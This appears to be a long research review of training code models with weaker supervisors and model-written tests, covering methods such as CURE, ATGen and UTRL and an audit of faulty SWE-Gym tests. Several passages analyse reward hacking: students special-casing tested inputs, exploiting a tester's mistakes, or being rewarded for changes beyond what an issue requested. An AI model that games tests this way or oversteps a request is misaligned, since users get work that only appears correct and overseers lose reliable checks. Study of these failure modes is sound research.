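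Wei and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from examples that resemble its own output, provided that the other models generating examples aren't much better. StarCoder2-15B scored 55.5% after training on its own data and 53.0% after training on data from the stronger DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which fits this explanation. But it scored 57.3% after training on CodeQwen's data, so resemblance isn't the only factor. The quality of the tasks could also explain some of these differences.

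In one comparison, GPT-4o, a much more capable model, wrote a program for each of CodeQwen's tasks, and these programs were not filtered. CodeQwen scored 65.9% after training on them, compared with 67.1% after training on its own filtered programs. The difference is only two problems, but it suggests that execution filtering and a familiar style can together make up for a large gap in ability between the models that wrote the programs.

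### When the weaker author can write more

In an appendix to their mathematics study, Bansal and colleagues tested whether a weaker model's lower compute per attempt is also an advantage on code. Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B wrote programs for the same 324 MBPP problems, and the researchers kept the programs that passed the tests supplied with the problems. As in mathematics, the smaller model made three attempts for each one by the larger. The researchers then tested the students on HumanEval.

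The 9B model solved more problems with three attempts at each than the 27B model did with one. The 27B model then learned about as much from the 9B model's programs as from its own, and two smaller students learned more from the 9B model's programs than from the 27B model's.

The larger model, with ten attempts, solved about the same share of the problems as the smaller model did with thirty, and which model's programs worked better depended on the student. Gemma-7B did better with the larger model's programs, while Gemma2-9B did better with programs it had written itself. (The caption to the chart of these results swaps the roles of the two models that wrote the programs, contradicting the rest of the paper.) The weaker model's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from solving more of the training problems, and it fades when the stronger model has enough attempts to solve them as well.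 The experiment used only 324 training problems, too few to show much more than that.

A weaker model's attempts take less compute, but they are useful only if someone can pick out the good ones. Bansal and colleagues tested this in mathematics by training students on solutions that had not been checked against known answers. For both Gemma models, more than 65% of these solutions ended in a wrong answer. Using a language model as a judge to filter them reduced this to about 25%. With or without the judge, students trained on the larger model's data did slightly better, so the weaker model lost the advantage it had when solutions were checked against known answers.

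The result was different when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the solutions. Data from the cheaper Flash remained better than Pro's even without an answer key. But without any filtering, two of the three students learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35. The researchers suggest that the larger set contained more bad solutions.

### How weak the author can be when the check is perfect

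With a perfect check, the weak author hardly needs to be any good, according to a theorem by Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*. Their training procedure repeats a cycle of three steps:

1. The student makes k attempts at every task, and the check keeps a correct one if there is any.
2. The weak author writes one answer to each task on which the student had no correct attempt. At least a share β of these answers must be correct, but nobody has to know which ones.
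3. The student trains on its own correct answers and on the weak author's unchecked ones. The weak answers in each round share a small total weight α, however many there are.

If β is above zero, the student's error rate on these tasks can fall below any chosen level ε. With α set equal to ε, and with enough attempts per task, it is sufficient to repeat the cycle T times, where

T ≥ (ln(2/ε) + 2) / β + 1

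Getting the error rate down to 5% takes 13 rounds if the weaker model is right half of the time, and 58 if it is right a tenth of the time. In the second case, with 374 tasks, the student must also make 141 attempts at each task in every round. The weaker model's quality changes only the speed of learning, as Rad and colleagues claim for noisy rewards.

The procedure works because a single correct answer to a task can lead to more. After training on it, the student will give that answer some of the time, so at least one of its k attempts is likely to be correct and pass the check. Correct answers to the task accumulate from round to round and eventually outnumber the few wrong ones.

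The assumptions are strong. The check must never make a mistake, and the student must reproduce the proportions of answers in its training data exactly. The weak model must also keep getting a share β right as the easy tasks drop out, which a fixed weak model probably can't do. If it can't solve any of the remaining tasks, β is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Amin and colleagues recognise that the share of good answers may fall sharply when only hard tasks remain, but argue that human supervisors could maintain it by correcting the improving student's near misses. The theorem covers only the tasks in the training set.

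That last restriction turned out to matter when they tried the procedure on MBPP. The student was Gemma 2 2B, which trained on 374 problems for five rounds, and trusted tests served as the check. The weak author was an untrained copy of the same model, so the student began no stronger than its supervisor. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Training data | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, best of 32 attempts | New problems |
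|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 69.8 | 27.4 |
| Solutions written by people (one round) | 92.5 | 99.7 | 25.8 |
| The student's own programs, unchecked | 22.7 | 39.6 | 19.4 |
| The student's own correct programs | 62.6 | 69.0 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus the copy's answers to failed problems | 69.0 | 84.0 | 32.8 |
| The same, but half of the copy's answers are wrong | 65.8 | 83.7 | 31.6 |

Training on unchecked programs lowered the student's score on new problems from 27.4% to 19.4%, while training on correct programs raised it to 32.0%. However, the share of training problems it could solve within 32 attempts didn't rise (69.8% before and 69.0% after). Training on its own correct programs made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve, as the elicitation view predicts.

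The copy's answers did extend that reach, to about 84% of the training problems, even when half of the answers were wrong. When the copy concentrated its attempts on problems that the student had failed, it solved some of them, but the student solved hardly any more new problems as a result. The student may have memorised particular solutions without learning anything general, and Amin and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small.

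The results with human solutions also show why studies should choose a ceiling carefully. The student trained on those solutions scored 25.8% on new problems, lower than the untrained model. A study that used this score as the ceiling would be comparing weak supervision with trusted supervision that had made the model worse.

### Learning from a slightly weaker teacher to repair software

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied bug repair in whole software projects instead of short exercises. The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct and the teacher was the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, the student solved 199 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues, and the teacher solved 192.

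A third model created the training tasks by changing working software so that some of its existing tests failed. The student and the teacher each made four attempts at every task, and an attempt succeeded only if it made the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The student learned to imitate the teacher's successful repairs on tasks where it had failed all four times and the teacher had succeeded at least twice. The student then tried again and trained further with GRPO on tasks where only some of its attempts succeeded and the teacher had succeeded more often.

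A student can improve by training on programs from a teacher that solves fewer tasks overall, because the teacher can still solve some tasks that the student can't, and the tests show which ones. On the 688 benchmark tasks that all three models completed, the trained student solved 208, the untrained student 195, and the teacher 192. The trained student solved 25 tasks that neither of the other two models solved.

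The gain of 13 tasks, or 1.9 percentage points, is encouraging but could easily be chance. When Liang and colleagues ran the untrained student three times on the full benchmark, its score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a gain of this size would often appear without any learning.

The 25 newly solved tasks aren't much stronger evidence. Suppose all three models have a 30% chance of solving a task on any one attempt. The probability that only the trained student solves it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. If the benchmark contained 170 such tasks, we would expect only the student to solve about 25 of them, even if it had learned nothing. Results did vary a lot from task to task. In a similar run with a stronger teacher, the student gained 65 tasks and lost 44.

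The training was also very light. In the round that the paper documents in detail, the student imitated 36 examples in five updates, followed by nine GRPO updates, all at an extremely low learning rate. That round appears to have used a stronger teacher, but if the run with the weaker teacher was similar, the student can hardly have learned much that was new. Any real improvement would more likely come from a small change in how it uses what it already knows.

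The results with other teachers support the same conclusion. Three stronger teachers, which solved 38.5%, 44.6% and 51.2% of the benchmark, produced students that solved 30.2%, 30.4% and 29.9% after one round. The weaker teacher's student solved 30.2% of a slightly different set of tasks. The teacher's ability seems to have made almost no difference, which might mean that the students' scores depended mostly on the tests and the student's existing skills. It might also mean that the training had too little effect for the teacher to matter. A run of the same length without any teacher would have helped to distinguish between these explanations for Qwen3.5-9B.

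Even if the gain is real, the experiment isn't a demanding test of weak supervision. At the start, the teacher solved only seven fewer tasks than the student. It also supplied only repairs, which were checked against the software's existing tests. The result therefore doesn't show how well a weak model would supervise if it also had to write the tests.

### Does the student repeat the supervisor's bugs?

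A student can surpass its supervisor and still pick up some of the supervisor's mistakes. None of the studies above compares the two models' wrong programs problem by problem, so their scores don't show whether this happened. A proper comparison would measure how often the student returns the same wrong outputs on problems the supervisor gets wrong. It would also need a second student, trained on a different author's programs, because models often make the same mistake independently.

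Wei and colleagues' training data would suit such a comparison, because their printed examples include bugs that a model's own tests wouldn't catch. One task is to count the non-overlapping occurrences of a string, and its description gives three as the count for "aba" in "abababa". The right answer is two, because the middle occurrence overlaps the others. The program counts overlapping occurrences and the test requires three, so a correct program would fail. Another task, written by Llama-3-8B, is to return a set of unique numbers. The program returns a list and the test requires a list, so a program that returned a set, as instructed, would fail.

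Whether a student adopts such a bug should depend on how often the supervisor makes it. If a program requires ten choices and the supervisor gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, only 35% of its programs will be correct. A student that learns these probabilities exactly but always picks the most probable option will get all ten choices right. But if the supervisor overlooks the word "distinct" in 60% of its programs for finding the second largest distinct value, the same student will overlook it every time, even though 40% of the examples were correct.

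Imitation can therefore remove a supervisor's random errors and make its systematic ones worse. This also helps to explain how CodeQwen could learn so much from failing programs, if they failed in many different ways. Wei and colleagues had the authors write with some randomness, but tested the students on their most probable answers. (The effect can't explain why the student beat the weaker authors in the table, since their scores also came from their most probable answers.)

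Some indirect evidence suggests that students don't simply inherit their supervisors' faults. In mathematics, Gemma2-9B reaches right answers by wrong reasoning more often than a larger model does. Bansal and colleagues used another language model to judge whether Gemma2-9B's students picked up this tendency, and found that they reasoned wrongly about as often as the larger model's students. But this compares only overall rates, so it could hide a few mistakes that one group of students did copy.

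Liang and colleagues examined individual repairs for only two tasks. In the web browser qutebrowser, the untrained student left one operation unprotected against a number too large to handle. The trained student protected it, as the teacher had, but with somewhat different code. In Open Library, the trained student wrote a helper function but never called it, so the bug remained. The untrained student and the teacher had each repaired this bug in two of three attempts, so the trained student doesn't seem to have copied the failure.

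A more worrying result comes from 2021, when OpenAI tested how buggy code in the prompt affected its Codex models. Before each HumanEval task, the prompt showed three other tasks with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse programs after the wrong solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code despite any earlier bugs helped only a little.

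Codex was imitating a careless programmer rather than copying particular mistakes, since the bugs in the prompt belonged to other tasks. The examples affected larger models more. If fine-tuning has a similar effect, a stronger student might pick up more of a weak supervisor's carelessness. The larger students in Burns and colleagues' study showed the opposite tendency, but they learned from labels, not programs. Nobody seems to have tested which tendency is stronger when a stronger model trains on a weaker model's programs.

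Giving less weight to code that the student considers unlikely might protect it from the weaker model's mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log p for each token in the example, where p is the probability that the student gives to that token. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) studies alternatives, including minimising −p, which multiplies each token's influence on the update by p. Suppose the student is writing a program to find the second-largest distinct number in a list, and gives a probability of 0.9 to removing duplicates and 0.1 to leaving them in. An example that wrongly leaves them in would have a tenth of its usual influence at that point, and a correct example would have nine tenths.

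This change outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on all four benchmarks in a trial with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was already good at programming. The training data consisted of 75,000 examples written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wasn't clearly weaker than the student, and the trial didn't measure whether the student copied fewer bugs. The method also gives less weight to everything the student assigns a low probability, including correct code that it hasn't yet learned to write, so it protects a student best on tasks where the student is already better than its supervisor.

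## Can a weaker model's tests replace trusted tests as the reward?

Several studies report that generated tests worked about as well as trusted ones when used as the reward in reinforcement learning. But most of the models that wrote the tests were at least as capable as the models being trained, or had trusted solutions to correct them, so these results are weaker evidence for supervision by weaker models than they first appear.

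### A small tester that was the better programmer

Wang and colleagues used their method, CURE, to train ReasonFlux-Coder-4B to write both programs and tests. They then used its tests as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model more than three times as large, and trained a second copy of the larger model on trusted tests. After 150 steps, the two copies had made similar gains in the share of their programs that were correct, the share of their tests that were correct, and their "best of 16" score. For this score, a model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem and submits the program that passes the most tests.

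Size is a poor guide to ability here. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B started out as Qwen3-4B, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. Even after CURE had shortened its reasoning by about a third, it used some 3,000 tokens to write one test for LiveBench. Averaging Wang and colleagues' results over their five problem sets gives these percentages:

| Model | Programs correct | Tests correct | Best of 16 |
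|---|---|---|---|
| The student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before training | 35.8 | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| The same model after 350 steps of CURE with trusted tests | 42.1 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before it became the tester | 63.4 | 52.4 | 69.0 |
| The tester, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | 64.9 | 78.5 | 70.8 |

The tester was smaller than the student it supervised, but it wrote correct programs 1.8 times as often, and most of that advantage predates CURE.

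Performance gap recovered (PGR) makes no sense here. If 42.1% stands in for the ceiling, a student that learned nothing would have a PGR of (35.8 − 64.9) / (42.1 − 64.9) = 1.28, which is higher than the PGR of 1 for a student that reached the ceiling.

The tester had also learned from trusted tests. In each round of CURE, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a task, and a computer runs every program on every generated test and on the task's trusted tests. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the trusted tests. Each generated test then earns a reward:

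- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

This reward estimates μ, the quantity that decides whether pooling tests helps, for one test at a time.

Suppose the task is to return the second largest distinct value in a list, and ten of the 16 programs are correct, four use `sorted(xs)[-2]`, and two always return 0. The easy test `f([1,2,3]) == 2` rejects only the two that always return 0 and earns +2. The harder test `f([3,3,2]) == 2` rejects all six wrong programs and earns +6. The mistaken test `f([3,3,2]) == 3` rejects the correct programs and passes the four that use `sorted(xs)[-2]`, so it earns −4. A test that no program passes earns 0 because it can't change the ranking.

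Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which gave 1 for any test that all the correct programs passed. This encouraged lax tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

CURE uses trusted tests to decide which programs count as correct, so everything the tester learns depends on them. Wang and colleagues present the fact that CURE needs no trusted programs as its main advantage, but a method can do without reference code and still rely on reference supervision, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*. The supervision evidently mattered a great deal here, because CURE raised the share of correct tests from 52.4% to 78.5% while the share of correct programs hardly changed. The CURE paper describes only one training set, 4,500 problems from CodeContests,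 so the tester was probably trained on the same problems that it later scored for the student.

### Choosing among finished programs

CodeRM-8B is a clearer case of a small model testing the programs of larger ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, built it by fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B on tests written by Llama3.1-70B. They first ran those tests on trusted solutions, had the larger model repair the ones that failed, and discarded tests that let wrong programs through. They then had CodeRM-8B write tests for other models' programs and chose the program that passed the most. The figures are percentages of problems solved, first with a single attempt and then with the chosen program:

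| Program writer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 → 72.0 | 49.2 → 66.7 | 12.0 → 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 → 78.0 | 70.5 → 76.0 | 20.6 → 21.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 73.7 → 78.7 | 69.3 → 72.4 | 25.3 → 27.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0 → 86.4 | 71.6 → 75.2 | 34.8 → 39.2 |

On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the weakest of the models writing programs gained far more than the others. On LiveCodeBench the strongest gained the most, probably because the weaker models seldom wrote a correct program that could be chosen. CodeRM-8B's tests were about as useful as those of Llama3.1-70B, the model it had learned from. Using Llama3.1-70B's tests to choose among Llama3-70B's programs gave a score of 78.5% on HumanEval+.

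The number of tests mattered too. In a preliminary experiment on HumanEval+, each program writer produced 200 programs per problem and other models wrote up to 100 tests. Going from one GPT-4o test to 100 added about 11 percentage points for Llama3-8B's programs and 5 for Llama3-70B's, with larger gains on harder problems. Gemma-2-27B's tests were much worse than Llama3.1-70B's when each model wrote only one, but about as good when each wrote 100. This supports the optimists' argument that quantity can make up for a tester's weakness. In one pairing, however, adding programs made the choice of program worse, as Chen, Hong and colleagues' analysis of counting passes predicts.

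None of this work trained the program writers. When tests are used only to choose among finished programs, a wrong test harms only the choice on that task. But a student rewarded for passing the tests can learn which wrong programs the tester accepts, so a tester that is good at choosing programs may still be a poor source of rewards.

Even for choosing among programs, CodeRM-8B's advantage doesn't extend to every model that writes them. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model with seven billion parameters and used CodeRM-8B's tests to choose among the 16 programs it wrote for each problem. The chosen programs solved 23.7% of the competition problems in TACO, slightly fewer than the 24.1% that the model solved with a single attempt. Choosing with the model's own tests raised this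 to 35.4%. On LiveCodeBench, CodeRM-8B's tests raised the score from 37.0% to 41.7%, but the model's own tests raised it to 48.8%.

The gain from using tests to choose among programs can also come from the tester's own programming ability. Choosing among 16 attempts with ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests raised GPT-4.1-mini's average over Wang and colleagues' five problem sets to 66.2%, from 59.2% with one attempt. But ReasonFlux-Coder-4B averaged 64.9% with one attempt of its own, so having it write the programs would have achieved most of that gain.

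### Training testers to find bugs

A good test needs an input that exposes a bug and the correct expected output for that input. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder, because the inputs that break programs are often unusual, and their outputs are the hardest to predict.

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a tester to predict correct outputs and expose bugs at the same time. The tester reads a task and a buggy program, then writes one input and its expected output. It earns rewards for following the format, for giving the same output as a trusted solution, and for making the buggy program fail. It can earn the last reward only if the expected output is right.

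The bugs also get harder during training. When the tester catches a bug, the trainer samples programs from GPT-4o-mini in search of one that passes the tester's latest test but fails the human-written tests. If it finds one, that program replaces the old one. On 911 buggy programs, the testers compared as follows:

| Tester | Expected output correct | Correct, and exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.6% | 14.4% |
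| UTGen 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGen 7B, with a fixed set of bugs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen 7B, with bugs that get harder | 74.4% | 37.0% |

UTGen, from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), is an earlier tester trained to imitate good tests. Most of ATGen's improvement over UTGen came from reinforcement learning, and the harder bugs added only 3 points.

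Li and colleagues also measured the conflict between exposing bugs and predicting correct outputs. When they rewarded the tester for every bug-exposing input, whether or not its expected output was correct, 62.6% of its inputs exposed the bug and 44.7% of its expected outputs were correct. When they rewarded it only for tests that met both requirements, the figures were 47.5% and 67.7%. The share of tests that met both stayed near 30% either way. This is discouraging for weak supervisors, because a weak model that looks for harder inputs will probably get more of the outputs wrong.

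They then kept the student fixed and changed the tester, which CURE's experiment did not do. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with tests from ATGen 7B, UTGen 7B or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training. The student trained with ATGen's tests clearly did best on both APPS and Codeforces, two sets of programming problems.

The training curves suggest why. The student's total reward was the average of three parts, two of which scored only the form of its answers. With the untrained tester, the student soon earned full marks on those two parts, and its total levelled off at about 0.7, so the share of tests it passed must have stalled at about a tenth. With ATGen's tests, the total kept rising.

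All three testers were larger than the student, so this isn't weak supervision either. The result still counts against replacing trusted tests with a weaker model's. The untrained tester had more than twice the student's parameters, yet the student learned little from its tests. Training the tester made the difference, and that training used trusted solutions to check every expected output.

In ATGen, GPT-4o-mini supplies the new bugs but isn't trained. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, which trains the tester and the coder in turn, so that each has to adapt as the other improves. The tester writes a set of tests for a task, and the trainer first removes every test that a trusted solution fails. The tester's main reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. If three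 of five tests remain and four of six programs fail at least one of them, this reward is 4/6, or 0.67.

A tester could also appear accurate by writing just one trivial test. A second reward guards against this by dividing the number of valid tests by the number written or by a set minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of ten, a tester that writes a single valid test earns 0.1.

The coder's reward is the share of the valid tests its program passes. Lee and colleagues found that a coder trained this way performed about as well as the same model trained on trusted tests. When they used tests from Qwen3-4B to choose among programs, the gain was 3.1 times as large after that model was trained as before.

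In UTRL, the trusted solution removes every test with a wrong expected output before the coder is scored, so the tester contributes little more than a choice of inputs. The coder's result therefore does not show that the tester's tests can replace trusted ones. The method also does not make the tester weaker than the coder, since both improve together. UTRL does show that a model can choose inputs about as usefully as people do, provided that something reliable supplies the outputs.

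Xu and colleagues go further and use a single model as tester and coder. Their method has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for any new test on which the trusted solution gives the expected output.
2. The model reads one of its own wrong programs and earns a reward only if the trusted solution passes its test and the wrong program fails it.

Starting with the second stage didn't work because the model almost never received any reward. The trainer therefore moves to the second stage once about 75% of the tests are correct.

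They justify the two stages with a bound on the chance of choosing a wrong program by counting passes. Let α be the probability that a test has the wrong expected output, and δ the lowest probability, over all the wrong programs, that a test is correct and rejects that program. If there is at least one correct program among N, the tests are independent and δ is greater than α, then K tests lead to a wrong choice with probability at most

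(N − 1) × e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

The first stage lowers α and the second raises δ. For 16 programs, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the bound guarantees a correct choice 95% of the time from about 127 tests. Unlike Wang and colleagues' theorem, it covers many wrong programs at once, but it also assumes the worst case, in which wrong programs pass every mistaken test. If 60% of tests are correct and half of those catch the bug, δ is only 0.3 while α is 0.4, so the bound gives no guarantee. Pooling could still work in that case if wrong programs seldom passed the mistaken tests.

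For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, the percentages of problems solved were:

| What the model practised | TACO, one attempt | TACO, chosen by its own tests | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen by its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Programs only | 11.2 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Tests only | 7.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
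| Both | 12.3 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 27.5 |

A seven-billion-parameter version improved from 14.4% to 24.1% on TACO with one attempt, and from 28.6% to 37.0% on LiveCodeBench, after practising both.

However, training scored the programs only with the trusted tests that came with the dataset, so the results can't show whether generated tests could replace them. The same model also wrote the programs and the tests, so the tester wasn't weaker than the coder. The table does show that practice at writing tests makes a model slightly better at writing programs, even if none of its programs ever earns a reward.

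### Repairing unreliable tests

Instead of training a better tester, one can repair the unreliable tests that models generate. One way is to run programs that are known to work and use their outputs as the expected outputs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used model-generated tests in the reward to train models to write faster programs. For each competition problem, a language model wrote ten small programs that generate inputs, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each. They ran human solutions on the inputs and kept only the tests on which those solutions produced the same output.

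If the task is to return the second largest distinct value, such a filter would set the expected output for [3,3,2] to 2, whatever the language model predicted. It would probably also drop [5,5], because correct human programs would behave differently on it. The filter therefore handles the tester's misreadings of the task and many of the cases the task leaves open.

The human solutions need checking too. When a new test fails a supposedly correct solution, the test may be invalid, the solution may be wrong, or the problem may allow several answers. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed tests and whole problems, and relabelled some solutions. This left about 430,000 new correctness tests, but only 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems. The dropped problems included ones with few correct solutions, which are presumably often the hard ones where a student most needs good tests. The study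 was about speed, so it doesn't isolate how much the filtered tests improved the students' correctness.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, combine two repairs, one for tests that miss bugs and one for tests that reject good programs. To find missed bugs, they collect programs that are nearly correct:

1. A language model writes faulty programs, and the pipeline keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. Of the programs that fail exactly the same tests, it keeps one.
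2. A language model reads several of these programs and writes tests meant to break them.
3. Another generated program checks that each input obeys the rules of the task, and a trusted solution supplies the expected output.
4. The pipeline keeps tests that break at least one faulty program, groups them by which programs they break, and takes some from each group.

The other repair is partial credit. A program earns 1.1 if it passes every test and −0.1 if it passes none. Otherwise it earns a tenth of the share that it passes, so a program that fails one test out of 40 earns 0.0975. Even small differences between these rewards can matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of the 40 tests is mistaken. Two attempts in a group of eight are correct and pass 39 tests, while six contain a bug and pass 30. With all-or-nothing rewards, every attempt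 earns the same, so the student learns nothing from the group. With partial credit, the correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as they would get if all 40 tests were correct.

Partial credit fails if a buggy attempt shares the tester's mistake. If one of the six buggy attempts instead passed all 40 tests, it would get an advantage of +2.65, while the two correct attempts would get −0.33. Partial credit helps when a mistaken test rejects every attempt, but it can't stop a student from learning an error that the tests reward.

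Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with each combination of tests and rewards. They compared the new tests with the existing ones from CodeContests+, an enlarged version of CodeContests. The figures are scores on LiveCodeBench:

| Tests | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests from CodeContests+ | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| New tests, without the input check | 66.0 | 67.2 |
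| New tests, with the input check | 67.8 | 68.4 |

The better tests helped more than partial credit did. Partial credit added 0.6 to 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, but the largest gain came with the unchecked tests, where one would expect partial credit to help most.

The input check rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and the researchers found by manual inspection that about 10% of the rest were still invalid. If each remaining test had an independent 10% chance of being invalid, only 1.5% of 40-test sets would contain no invalid tests, and correct programs would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The student scored 67.8 with that reward, so either the invalid tests must be concentrated in a minority of problems, or correct programs must often pass them anyway.

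A truly weak supervisor couldn't carry out either repair as described, because both take their expected outputs from trusted solutions. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence among their method's limitations. Without trusted solutions, a weak supervisor has to rely on agreement among its own programs. The survey by Liang and colleagues describes ConVerTest, which screens tests partly in this way, and warns that agreement alone can preserve a shared misunderstanding. If 12 of a supervisor's 16 programs used `sorted(xs)[-2]`, a majority vote would set the expected output for [3,3,2] to 3, and the filter would keep the test that rewards the bug.

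## Which errors in the tests does the student learn?

When a weak supervisor writes a wrong test, its student may copy the error, learn to exploit it, or be unaffected by it. For example, a test for a function that returns the second largest distinct value in a list might wrongly expect 3 from `[3,3,2]`. A student that copies the error starts writing `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which is also wrong for other lists whose largest value is repeated. A student that exploits the error passes the test without doing the task, for example by special-casing the tested list. If the student's attempts all pass the test or all fail it, the error gives no signal under GRPO.

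Whether the student learns the error depends heavily on how often it already makes it. If a quarter of its attempts contain the bug, about 90% of groups of eight attempts include at least one that passes the mistaken test. If 1% of attempts contain it, only 8% of groups do. A student that understands the task is therefore fairly unlikely to learn its supervisor's misreading, but it also learns nothing from that task.

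Experimenters can't distinguish these outcomes by scores on new problems. To detect copying, they have to look for the same mistake in the student's later programs. To detect exploitation, they need a more reliable way than the tests to check whether passing programs are correct. Errors that give no signal are easier to find, because experimenters can see in the training records which groups of attempts all earned the same reward, but they still have to work out which of those groups had faulty tests.

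### An audit that ran every suspected error

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 repair tasks from public software projects. Each task gives the student a project and an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a change. The student doesn't see the tests, which come from the developers who resolved the issue. The audit therefore shows how imperfect tests affect training, but not what kind of tests a weak model writes.

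Collections like this one usually include a task if the developers' fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. This check doesn't show whether other correct fixes would pass or whether wrong ones would fail.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each check that a fix has to turn from failing to passing. They saw the developers' fix but not how often any model had solved the task. If either suspected that a check would reject correct fixes, coding agents wrote fixes that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix in the detail that raised the suspicion, then ran the tests on them. A check counted as wrong only if it rejected such a fix and the model that wrote the fix considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two models disagreed or were unsure, they also reviewed each other's fixes and debated, which cleared 171 of them.

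A fix that passed the tests counted as wrong only if it met a similar standard. Both models had to judge it incorrect, and a script had to give the same output on the original code and the developers' version but a different output on the suspect fix. Such a script can only show that a fix broke something that used to work, so it misses fixes that only partly repair the reported bug.

Of the 2,001 tasks whose checks the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a check that rejects correct fixes. About half of these checks tested behaviour not described in the issue. Others required an exact wording, a particular interface or an arbitrary design choice.

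One issue in moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, reported that removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error. The hidden test also required a specific error message, which wasn't in the issue. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that the researchers later trained, failed this task in all eight attempts. After they added the message to the issue, the model succeeded in seven of eight.

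On 154 tasks with such additions, the model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task, while its results on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. This is good evidence that the missing information had been the obstacle, although some additions may have helped in other ways. One added sentence, for example, also gave the location of the fix in the code.

Two of the researchers also checked a sample by hand without knowing the verdicts. For tasks that the model never solved, they agreed in all 8 flagged cases that neither the issue nor the project settled what the check required. For tasks that it sometimes solved, they agreed in only 25 of 37 flagged cases, so some of those verdicts may be too harsh.

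### Faulty tests on tasks the student never solves

Zhang and colleagues drew 512 training tasks from the original collection. Before training, the model had failed all eight attempts on 77 of them and solved the other 435 at least once but not every time. The tests rejected correct fixes on 74% of the never-solved tasks and 20% of the sometimes-solved ones. The gap was about as large when the researchers counted only verdicts that both models supported (68% and 13%). It also appeared in labels that other researchers had assigned by hand (61% and 21%).

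When a model never solves a task, faulty tests are often the reason. Difficulty can also contribute, since a task can be hard and have bad tests. In a larger pool of tasks, the model got 16 more attempts at those it had never solved, each with a larger budget. The tests were faulty on 79% of the tasks it still couldn't solve and on 34% of those it now could.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the same pattern. Its judge, a language model that can explore the project and run commands, rates whether a task's instructions are clear and whether its tests match them. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those that a small Qwen model never solved. The judge rates whole tasks, so its ratings don't show which check is at fault.

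Zhang and colleagues then tracked the faulty tests through three GRPO runs on the 512 original tasks. The never-solved tasks with faulty tests accounted for about 430 groups of eight attempts, and rewards differed within only 21 of those groups. The sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests accounted for about 640 groups, and rewards differed within 461. Those 461 made up a fifth of all the groups from which the student could learn.

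The never-solved tasks mostly provided no learning signal through the end of training, since only 0.8% of attempts at them earned a reward. But a rare success can teach the student the wrong behavior. Another moto issue was a request for one function to return long lists in pages, and the tests also required this of a second function that the issue didn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the second function's test. The only attempt that earned a reward changed both functions, so in that group the student learned to do more than the user had requested.

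On the sometimes-solved tasks, the errors affected the reward more often. One pandas issue proposed a warning for users of an outdated feature but didn't give the warning's text, and the test required the developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two used the exact sentence and earned the reward, and four others failed only because of their wording. In the two successful attempts, the model may have memorized the sentence from pandas' public code or guessed it from similar warnings.

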